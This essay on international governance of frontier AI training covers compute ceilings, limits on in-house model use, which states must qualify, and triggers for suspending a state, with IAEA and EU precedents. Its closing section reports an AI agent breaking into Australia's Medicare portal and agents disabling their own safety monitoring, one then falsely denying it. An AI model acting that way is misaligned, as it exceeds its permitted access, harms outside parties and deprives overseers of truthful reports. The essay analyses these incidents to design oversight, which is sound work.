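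Improvements in training methods also increase what the ceilings permit. If the ceilings rise from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP over four years, while methods improve at the threefold yearly rate used earlier, a model trained at the final ceiling would match one that needed 8.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the first year's methods. That is 8,100 times the first ceiling, although the ceiling itself would have risen only a hundredfold.

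Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After a discovery like that, the council would need to lower the ceilings quickly, even for states that had done nothing wrong.

Whoever writes the ceiling must also decide what counts toward it. The MIRI draft counts any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a company could use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and generating that material adjusts no weights. A ceiling should cover all the compute behind a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it started from and to produce its data.

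The council could instead approve runs one at a time, as the MIRI draft does in its monitored band. This is safer than a ceiling, since a small run can use a dangerous new method, but it lets a rival government refuse each run and regularly see the company's code. Engineers also change their plans during training, so the draft lets its technical body approve a set of small changes in advance. The body can also presume approval for some kinds of safe work. A reasonable compromise would require approval for a state's first run at each new ceiling and for any run using a new method, and presume it for the rest.

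### Using and releasing the models

Much of the danger may come from a company using a finished model in-house to build the next one, which a ceiling on training doesn't prevent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest several limits on such use in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They developed these ideas for the United States in only about a week and call them tentative, but think they could also work internationally.

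Under one of their proposals, a company might have to use at least 70 percent of its computing to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety work, whose code and results it would publish. Auditors then wouldn't have to judge whether a project is really about safety, because a company has little reason to hide a commercial advance in work its competitors can read. At most 5 percent would be left for everything else. On the 100,000-chip site, an unpublished run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have only 5,000 chips and take 19 months instead of 29 days. The shares would therefore slow a company down even if its state had a generous ceiling.

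Another proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months or so earlier. This would lengthen each cycle of AI building AI, giving people more time to find out whether a model was trying to shape its successor. Auditors would have to tell when staff were using a model for AI research, which is hard when the same model also writes the company's ordinary software.

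In the system Lifland and colleagues prefer, once regulators were ready for it, independent assessors would estimate the danger directly and the government would set a maximum, for example less than 1 percent existential risk a month. A risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year, which few governments would knowingly accept. The estimates would also vary a lot between assessors, as METR's difficulties at Anthropic suggest.

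Public release needs separate limits, because some kinds of release are much harder to undo than others. A company can delete a model it has kept to itself. If it sells access to the model over the internet, it can cut customers off, but some may already have used its answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Once it publishes the weights, it can't get them back. A state might therefore be allowed to train models up to one ceiling but sell access only to models within the ceiling below, and it might have to ask the council before any company published weights.

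The council should also require qualified states to share safety findings. A company that discovered its tests had missed a dangerous ability, or that a model had broken out of a test environment, would tell the assessing body within days, and the body would warn the other states. Reporting would cause the company some embarrassment but reveal few trade secrets. Findings that would help an attacker, such as a reliable way around a model's refusals, should go only to people who can fix the problem. States should not share details of better training methods through this system, since those details would help anyone training in secret.

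### Whose qualification counts

A training run often involves more than one country. In May 2025 the American company OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi with American-designed chips. Its first 200 megawatts would power about 200,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days. Someone has to decide whether the United States, the Emirates or both must qualify before OpenAI could carry out such a run there.

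The MIRI draft's wording, "any entity within its jurisdiction", clearly covers a data centre on a state's territory, but may not cover work that the state's companies do abroad. Three obvious rules could settle this. A territory rule would require the state where the chips are located to be qualified. A nationality rule would require the developer's home state to be qualified. A double rule would require both states to be qualified and would apply the lower of their two ceilings.

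Governments have combined rules based on territory with rules based on nationality before. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban the weapons on its territory and to extend its criminal law to its citizens who work on them abroad. But the duty to cover work abroad applies to people and not to companies, which can change nationality much more easily.

Chinese companies already train models abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. These companies went abroad because American export controls kept the best chips out of China. A company from a country that had failed its review would also have a reason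 to train abroad.

| Case | Territory rule | Nationality rule | Double rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains in Abu Dhabi | The Emirates must qualify | The United States must qualify | Both must qualify |
| A Chinese company trains on rented chips in Malaysia | Malaysia must qualify | China must qualify | Both must qualify |
| A company from an unqualified state moves its training to the easiest qualified state | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
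| A company from a qualified state trains in a country nobody has reviewed | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

The territory rule is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can visit a building and the host can cut its power. But it would reward lenient hosts. A small state that passed its review and wanted rent from data centres would attract companies whose own governments had failed, and the more of them it hosted, the more reluctant its regulator would be to upset them. The nationality rule prevents that, but it allows the weights to be kept in a country where no one has checked the building's guards, its staff or the local laws.

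The double rule closes both gaps, but I expect it would mostly burden honest companies, which would need two governments to agree.

 

The rule also has a weakness, because a company can change its nationality. If a developer from a state that failed qualification moved its headquarters to the lenient host, it would satisfy both halves of the rule. The agreement could look past the registered address to the people who own the company and direct its training, but that test can point to more than one country. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to a Californian company. A cautious agreement would require that every state with a strong claim to be the company's home be qualified, and would apply the lowest of their ceilings. The assessing body would also have to hold small hosts to the same tests as everyone else.

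The state that supplied the chips should have no say over individual training runs. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so requiring the supplier's consent would give Washington a veto over nearly every large run. The supplier can have its say when the chips are transferred. Under the MIRI draft, states must give 14 days' notice of a transfer and the technical body must approve it. For transfers abroad, both the sending and the receiving state must coordinate with that body. The suitcases in Malaysia show the limits of checking transfers, since no chips crossed a border.

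### Three invented states over six years

The states, dates and costs in this example are invented. State A has several AI companies and qualifies in Year 1. State B has a strong regulator and companies that obey it. State B lets inspectors count its chips, as the pause requires, but refuses the closer access to companies that qualification requires. State C has no AI company of its own but hosts foreign-owned data centres.

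Under the double rule, a state's ceiling rises tenfold after two clean years, provided the shared condition holds for the next level. Other states stay at 10²⁴ FLOP. State A's companies test each new model for a year and then sell access to it worldwide. From Year 5, the council lets them sell access to newly trained models only in qualified states.

The last column gives B's lag, the number of years of progress between A's best model and the best one B can use, assuming that methods improve threefold a year. In Year 3, for example, A trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, while the best model on sale is a year old and used 10²⁵. A's model is ahead by a factor of 10 in compute and 3 in methods, or 30 in total. Since 3³·¹ is about 30, B is about three years behind.

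| Year | State A's companies may train | State B | State C | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁵ at home | Trains up to 10²⁴ | Under review | 2 years |
| 2 | 10²⁵ at home or in C | Trains up to 10²⁴, buys access to A's first models | Qualifies, hosts runs up to 10²⁵ | 1 year |
| 3 | 10²⁶ at home, 10²⁵ in C | The same | Hosts up to 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| 4 | 10²⁶ at home or in C | The same, now with a 10²⁶ model | Hosts up to 10²⁶ | 1 year |
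| 5 | 10²⁷ at home, 10²⁶ in C | The same, with a newer 10²⁶ model | Hosts up to 10²⁶ | 3 years |
| 6 | 10²⁷ at home or in C | No newer model to buy | Hosts up to 10²⁷ | 4 years |

For the first five years, B benefits from refusing. Without A's models it would be about two years behind at first, four years behind in Years 3 and 4, and six from Year 5. By buying access, it stays within about three years without admitting anyone to its companies. It can narrow the gap further by distilling A's models into its own, within its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues make a similar point about China, which would have weaker American models to distil or steal if the United States slowed down. If one of A's companies published its weights, B would gain even more, because it could run the model on its own chips and the council could not later take it away.

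Whether B changes its mind depends on how bad it considers each option. Suppose its government considers close inspection as bad as being two and a half years behind. Once qualified, B could buy A's newest models again and would be about one year behind, so complying would be as bad as a lag of 3.5 years. Leaving the agreement would be as bad as a lag of five years, because other states would stop selling B chips and access to models. Refusing inspection is B's best choice through Year 5, but in Year 6 its lag reaches four years and complying becomes its best choice. Since a review takes a year, a government that planned ahead would apply as soon as the council announced the new limit on sales.

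If B made its own chips, leaving would cost it only 3.3. It would still refuse until Year 5, but in Year 6 it would leave. With 100,000 chips, it could then complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months. The lag determines when B acts, but whether it complies or leaves depends on the relative costs of each. The council would therefore be unwise to cut off A's models before making inspection easier to accept, perhaps with the proof-based methods that keep a company's code private, or raising the cost of leaving by limiting chips.

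A real government wouldn't reduce its secrets to a number of years, and the lags would be longer if a ban on research slowed improvements in methods. If AI systems began to speed up their own development, as some people who worry about head starts expect, B might panic at a lag of a few months, long before Year 6.

Under a territory rule, B would never face the choice. Its companies could rent chips in C and train there with 10²⁵ FLOP from Year 2, 10²⁶ from Year 4 and 10²⁷ from Year 6. B would never be more than about two years behind A, and its companies would have no inspectors in their home offices. Under a nationality rule, C would not need to qualify at all, and A's companies could move a run of 10²⁶ FLOP there in Year 3 without anyone testing whether the site could keep the weights safe.

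If B does apply in Year 6, it qualifies in Year 7 and, on A's timetable, reaches 10²⁷ in Year 11, which is little reward for opening its companies to foreigners. The council could let B move up faster, with perhaps six months at each ceiling, because A's runs would already have tested the shared condition at those sizes and only B's own record would be missing.

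## Suspending and revoking a qualification

In the six-year example, no qualified state broke a rule. A real council would eventually face a state that had broken one, or that other governments suspected of doing so. It would need to stop that state's training quickly without shutting the state out for good. Suspension halts training temporarily, while revocation ends the state's permission to train until it qualifies again.

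### Permission that runs out

A permission to train can last until the council withdraws it, or expire unless the council renews it. The choice matters most when governments disagree. If the United States and China each hold a veto and permission lasts until withdrawn, either can keep its own permission by voting no, whatever its companies have done. If permission instead expires after two years, either can end its rival's by refusing to renew it. Governments could abuse both rules, but refusing renewal out of spite only stops safe training, while a government that vetoes a withdrawal to protect itself may allow unsafe training to continue.

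Renewal by vote would still be hard on honest states. In the earlier invented example, two wary rivals let a single step through 81 percent of the time, so a state that had done nothing wrong would have only a 35 percent chance (0.81⁵) of winning the five renewals in a row needed to cover ten years. Under a better rule, the assessing body would renew the permission on its own findings, and the council could refuse only by a majority that names the test the state has failed. The state would still have to keep producing evidence, but no single rival could end its permission.

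The IAEA already has to renew its broader conclusion about a state every year. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must first have dealt with any anomalies or unanswered questions. If it can't, it draws a weaker conclusion or none, and nobody has to accuse the state of anything.

A few states have lost the conclusion this way. The summary of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) mentions one unnamed state that had received the conclusion before but did not receive it for 2019. Ukraine was on the 2014 list of states with lighter inspections, which require the conclusion, but has since lost the conclusion because of the war, through no fault of its own. Officials probably find it easier to let a conclusion lapse when doing so doesn't imply guilt.

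Assessors can also delay withdrawing a qualification for a very long time. The IAEA spent nearly two decades drawing safeguards conclusions for states that kept an outdated exemption for small quantities of nuclear material, and did not give notice that it would stop until 2024 (IAEA, 2024). Those states had almost nothing to inspect. A state that lost its training permission would have to halt its largest runs, so its government would put far more pressure on the assessors.

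### What should trigger a suspension

The council should write down its triggers for suspension and revocation before it needs them. Past EU accession treaties included safeguard clauses, which let the EU act against a new member that breaks its commitments. Subotić (2026), in *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses*, notes that these clauses referred vaguely to serious breaches and appropriate measures. He wants future treaties to name the conduct, such as misuse of EU funds or persistent failure to enforce EU law, and to list the likely penalties. Governments would then know what to avoid and have less to argue about afterwards. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says*, reports that Montenegro, the candidate closest to joining, accepts new safeguard clauses only if they rest on objective criteria.

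The triggers below are an invented example for frontier training.

| Event | Evidence that justifies a temporary halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | Missing chips, unexplained data traffic or a credible witness | The company's runs, or the whole state's if officials knew |
| Refused or delayed inspection | The refusal itself | All frontier training in the state |
| Theft of weights | Signs that a copy has left the site | The developer's runs |
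| An AI system breaks into outside systems | Logs from the developer or the victim | The system's internet access, and the developer's new runs |
| Late report of a serious incident | The dates | The developer's runs, or the whole state's if the regulator kept quiet |
| Regulator loses the power to stop a run | A new law or a failed drill | All new runs in the state |

The last column separates a company's fault from a government's. If one company is careless and the regulator catches it and acts, its competitors should keep their permission to train. If the regulator knew and did nothing, inspectors can no longer rely on it to oversee any company, and all frontier training in the state has to stop.

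The agreement needs a separate rule for when the shared condition fails. If researchers discovered that the approved tests miss a dangerous fault, every qualified state would have to stop training on the same day, including those with perfect records. Governments would want to avoid the label if the agreement called this a suspension, and one whose scientists made the discovery might not report it. A general halt that blames nobody would be easier to declare.

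### How strong the evidence must be

IAEA inspectors report a problem to the Director General, who takes it to the Board, and the Board decides whether to find the state in non-compliance with its agreement. If it does, the agency's statute requires it to call for a remedy and report the matter to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. The standard inspection agreement also allows the Board to report a state on weaker evidence, when it finds that the agency can't verify that no material has gone missing. A government therefore can't avoid a referral simply by withholding information from inspectors.

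The consequences of a referral to the Security Council vary. In 1992 Romania's new government told the IAEA about breaches under its predecessor. The agency's Board asked for a report to the Security Council "for information purposes", as Rockwood recounts, and Romania faced no further consequences. In 1993 the Board referred North Korea, which had refused to let inspectors see places that might explain the errors in its declaration. The Security Council urged the country to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, since China would probably have vetoed them. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

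Iran's case shows how long it can take to establish a breach. IAEA inspectors visited three undeclared places in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. In 2025 the head of the IAEA told the Board that the agency had been asking Iran for an explanation ever since. The Board had also requested a full assessment, which the agency delivered as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Five months after the war, inspectors still had no access to the affected sites, and the agency said it had lost track of the nuclear material there, according to PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

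A council that waited five years for certainty about a training run would be judging a model several generations old. It can act sooner if it accepts weaker evidence for a short halt than for a revocation. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, B the harm a halt prevents if it is, and C the cost of the halt if it isn't. Halting makes sense when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

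Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly halting a state's training for a month does 1 unit of harm and letting a dangerous run finish does 20. The council should then order the halt if it thinks there is more than about a 5 percent chance (1/21) that the suspicion is right. Revocation adds less protection, because training has already stopped by then, and a mistake does more harm. If a justified revocation prevents 10 units of harm and a wrongful one does 30, the council should be at least 75 percent sure the suspicion is right before revoking.

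With a 5 percent standard, most of the states the council halted could be innocent. That is tolerable only if the halt is brief, ends automatically when inspectors clear the state, and doesn't count against the state's record. Such a low standard would also tempt a rival to invent suspicions, so secret intelligence should justify a short-notice inspection but never a suspension by itself. Inspectors can then check the claim, and if the state refuses to admit them, the council can act on the refusal, which everyone can see.

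### Who can act

The EU's strongest penalty for a member is suspending its voting rights under Article 7 of the EU treaty, but every other member must first find that the state has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in 2018 over concerns about its courts, media, corruption and checks on government. *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link* (Marović and Barbullushi, 2026) reports that the procedure stalled in the Council and Hungary's conduct did not change. Poland faced the same procedure at the time, and Hungary's government had promised to veto any penalty against Poland. Two members of an AI council could protect each other in the same way, even if neither could vote on its own case.

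The safeguard clauses worked faster because they required no vote. The European Commission could use them on its own initiative or at a member state's request. In December 2006, just before Bulgaria joined the EU, the Commission used one to keep Bulgarian airlines out of the internal aviation market because of poor safety oversight. It lifted the restriction in September 2008, after inspections showed a big improvement.

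Croatia backed down even sooner. Three days before it joined the EU in July 2013, it changed its law so that it wouldn't have to surrender suspects wanted by other member states for crimes committed before August 2002. In September the Commission moved to withhold €120 million meant for preparing Croatia's borders, and Subotić reports that the government agreed to reverse the change a week later. Both disputes concerned a narrow rule that a government could change without risking its hold on power, so they are weak evidence that a defence ministry would give up a secret training run as easily.

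The Iran deal had a cleverer voting rule, under which no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to stop sanctions from returning. Any party to the deal could tell the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA Board in November treated the old resolutions as back in effect. Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid, so the rule did not ensure that every country would enforce the sanctions.

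An AI agreement could combine these arrangements. The head of the assessing body could halt a state's runs for 30 days. The MIRI draft gives its director-general a similar emergency power over the thresholds. The halt would then continue unless a majority of the council, excluding the accused state, voted to lift it. Revocation would need a majority in favour because it is harder to undo. Washington and Beijing would both dislike giving an international official the power to halt their runs, but they might accept it more readily if the official could act only on the published triggers.

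### Why leverage falls after entry

The EU has more ways to put pressure on candidates than on members. Under rules adopted in 2020, the Commission can propose at any time to pause a candidate's talks on some or all subjects, reopen closed chapters, reduce funds and withdraw early benefits. The EU loses almost all of these options once the country joins, because it has already granted the membership it was using as leverage. The same would happen in AI if qualification were permanent, and the qualified state would also have the more capable models it had trained since qualifying.

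Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 with unfinished reforms, so the Commission set goals for their courts and for fighting corruption, and published regular reports on their progress. If they fell short, other members could stop recognising their court judgments, but the Commission never used that penalty. Romania strengthened its anti-corruption bodies when its own politicians wanted to, while Bulgaria met many of the goals on paper but did little about high-level corruption.

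Marović and Barbullushi conclude that the reports mattered only when something tangible depended on them. The EU suspended some funds in 2008 and 2009, and from 2010 France and Germany linked the two countries' progress to their entry into the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. The link had no legal basis, but both governments wanted to join the area. Entry was a second reward that the EU had not yet granted, and an AI council could also hold back a second reward, such as the next training ceiling.

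Withholding money has worked better on Hungary than Article 7, though not as well as the sums might suggest. In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds under a new rule protecting the budget. Under this and other conditions, the EU was withholding about €22 billion in regional funds and €5.8 billion in recovery grants. Hungary then changed how it governs its courts, and in December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion, the day before a summit at which Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was threatening to block accession talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament thought the reforms inadequate and sued the Commission. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion because it had not met the conditions in time.

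Marović and Barbullushi judged in February 2026 that Hungary had often tailored its reforms narrowly to unlock frozen funds while keeping political control of key institutions. They also think the pressure came too late, after the government had taken over the institutions that the pressure was meant to protect. Their evidence comes from a handful of countries, and Hungary's government had other reasons to act as it did. Still, freezing the funds brought changes in Hungary that four years of Article 7 proceedings had not.

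The EU now wants stronger tools before it admits anyone else. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed extending the period for using the existing safeguard clauses, which past treaties limited to three years after entry, and adding an "institutional safeguard" for the worst cases (The Brussels Times, *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members*, 2026). The new measure could include suspending a country's votes in the Council during its first 15 years of membership (Reuters, *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members*, 2026). Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, said that members who respected the rules would not even notice the safeguards, but that for others they "must bite hard" (European Western Balkans, *Montenegro's EU accession treaty should be the first of a new generation*, 2026).

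EU member governments haven't settled the details of probation for new members. Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) appeared in mid-November. Nine days later, Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026) described a draft treaty with a ten-year probation period and a Commission plan to keep monitoring the country. Some members questioned the plan's value. Subotić also favours ten years, which covers more than two full terms of government. An earlier three-year limit let a government wait until the clauses expired.

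Lawyers disagree about whether new EU members should face rules that don't apply to older ones. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, compares the proposal to an Article 7 procedure for new members only, with much lower thresholds and a much broader scope. He argues that the proposal undermines the equality of member states and of their citizens. Díez Sánchez (2026), in *Wider Always Meant Unequal*, replies that enlargement has always created lasting inequalities, some of which the EU's court has endorsed. An AI agreement would avoid this problem if the same triggers applied permanently to every qualified state, beginning with the first. Its founders would have to accept them too, which the EU's existing members have not had to do.

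### What a delay costs

The Croatian case took more than two months from the change in the law to the Commission's response, which is quick for the EU. A data centre with 100,000 chips delivers about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so in 90 days it would deliver:

90 × 3.5 × 10²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A state with a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP could finish three of its largest permitted runs while the council was deciding whether to stop it. The table also gives the figures for a site with the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, the projected size of Colossus 2.

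| Time before training stops | 100,000 chips | 1.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

At the larger site, even a three-day wait is too long, so the halt has to come before the hearing. Inspectors on the premises could ask the operator to pause the run and save a copy of the partly trained model, so that training could continue from the same point if the suspicion proved false. An honest company would lose time and pay for idle chips, but it would keep the work it had already done. A pause also does little enough harm that the national regulator could order it the same day, as the qualification tests require, without waiting for the international body.

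### Getting the permission back

EU experience suggests that suspended states recover fastest when they know exactly what to fix. Bulgaria's aviation restrictions lasted 21 months, and Croatia's dispute ended within days of the Commission acting, while the broad monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania ran for 17 years. Subotić draws the same distinction between narrow breaches and general weakness. General weakness is also harder to fix, which may explain part of the difference in recovery time.

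A suspension notice should therefore name each fault and the evidence that would show it was fixed. If a regulator failed to stop a run, for example, the evidence might be a new law and two successful surprise drills. The assessing body would have 30 days to check the repair, and the suspension would end once the body was satisfied. The council shouldn't vote again, because a rival could then keep the state out for reasons unrelated to the fault. The old EU clauses came close to this, since they required the Commission to lift its measures once the country had met its commitment.

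The European Policy Centre's *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro* recommends time limits on safeguards, with extensions only by qualified majority after a Commission assessment. The same rule would suit restrictions that follow a suspension, such as extra inspections, which could otherwise continue for years because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting them.

A state that had recovered could restart one ceiling lower and earn back its old one. If it had reported the fault itself, as South Korea did with its nuclear experiments, it could return to its old ceiling at once. After a revocation, the state would have to repeat the full review, and the assessors would have good reason to doubt documents they had once accepted.

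### What a council can't take back

The EU can stop paying a member, and the IAEA can inspect a state more often after withholding its safeguards conclusion. An AI council can stop new training runs, but companies still have the models they have already trained. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete the file, but they couldn't show that no other copy existed.

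| What a state gains | Can others withdraw it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for new training runs | Yes, the same day | It may train anyway on the chips it has |
| Electricity for declared chips | Yes, if the government cooperates | Its officials control the switch |
| New chips and spare parts | Yes, with effects over months or years | Weak against a state that makes its own |
| Access to other states' models | Yes, within days | Distilled copies remain |
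| Foreign customers | Yes, by law | Online services are hard to block |
| A vote on the council | Yes | It may leave the agreement |
| Trained weights | No | Copies are cheap and easy to hide |
| Know-how and trained staff | No | People remember what they learned |

The council should also continue to give a suspended state warnings about dangerous faults in AI systems, because those warnings protect people in other countries too.

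Revoking a qualification does little about the head start. A suspension also has to cover companies' in-house use of their best models for AI research, and inspectors would have to check the computers that run those models as well as the ones that train them.

A suspended state could leave the agreement with four months' notice and legally resume training before a slow council finished its inquiry. The council has the most influence over a state that still needs something from the others, such as imported chips or approval to train up to the next ceiling, which is another reason to raise the ceilings in stages.

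### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Suppose that the United States had already qualified under the invented triggers above and that OpenAI was training within its limits.

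The breach alone would have stopped OpenAI's new runs and cut off the agent's internet access. Logs would have been enough evidence, and it wouldn't have mattered that the damage was small, because the agent had broken into a foreign government's system without permission. The breach would not have suspended the rest of the United States. Google and Anthropic had no part in it, and stopping them would have done nothing to fix OpenAI's agent.

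Whether the delay should have led to suspending the whole country depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it knew in June, its reports were weeks or months late measured against New York's 72-hour deadline or California's 15-day one. But those deadlines are for telling state officials, and California's law mostly defines a critical incident by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a minor breach might not have counted. An agreement would need a broader definition and a duty to warn the affected country. If OpenAI found out only in September, its reports weren't late, but its monitoring had missed an agent breaking into a government portal. That is possible, since in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

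If the American regulator had known and kept quiet, the trigger would rightly have suspended the United States. But no federal law required OpenAI to tell a regulator, so the United States would have failed the domestic oversight test and could not have qualified.

The case for a wider suspension is stronger if the breach was part of a pattern. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Under an agreement, the assessing body would compare that list with the reports the regulator had received at the time. If the regulator had not received reports of most of these cases, the council should suspend the United States' qualification until the regulator could show that it learned of such incidents within days. One late report can be a mistake, but a dozen would give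 the council little reason to trust the regulator's assurances about every other American company.

The Medicare case would also have tested the voting rules. The United States would surely have vetoed its own suspension if the rules had allowed it. If they had not, China would have had good reason to press for the longest possible halt, while Australia, the injured party, depends on the United States for its defence. A 30-day halt ordered by an official, with published conditions for lifting it, would have required the least from all three governments.

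A suspension would have worked far better in June than in September. In June, OpenAI could have paused its runs for a few weeks while engineers found out why the agent had attacked the portal. Over the next three months, a site with 100,000 chips could have trained three new models at the 10²⁶ ceiling, possibly with the same fault.
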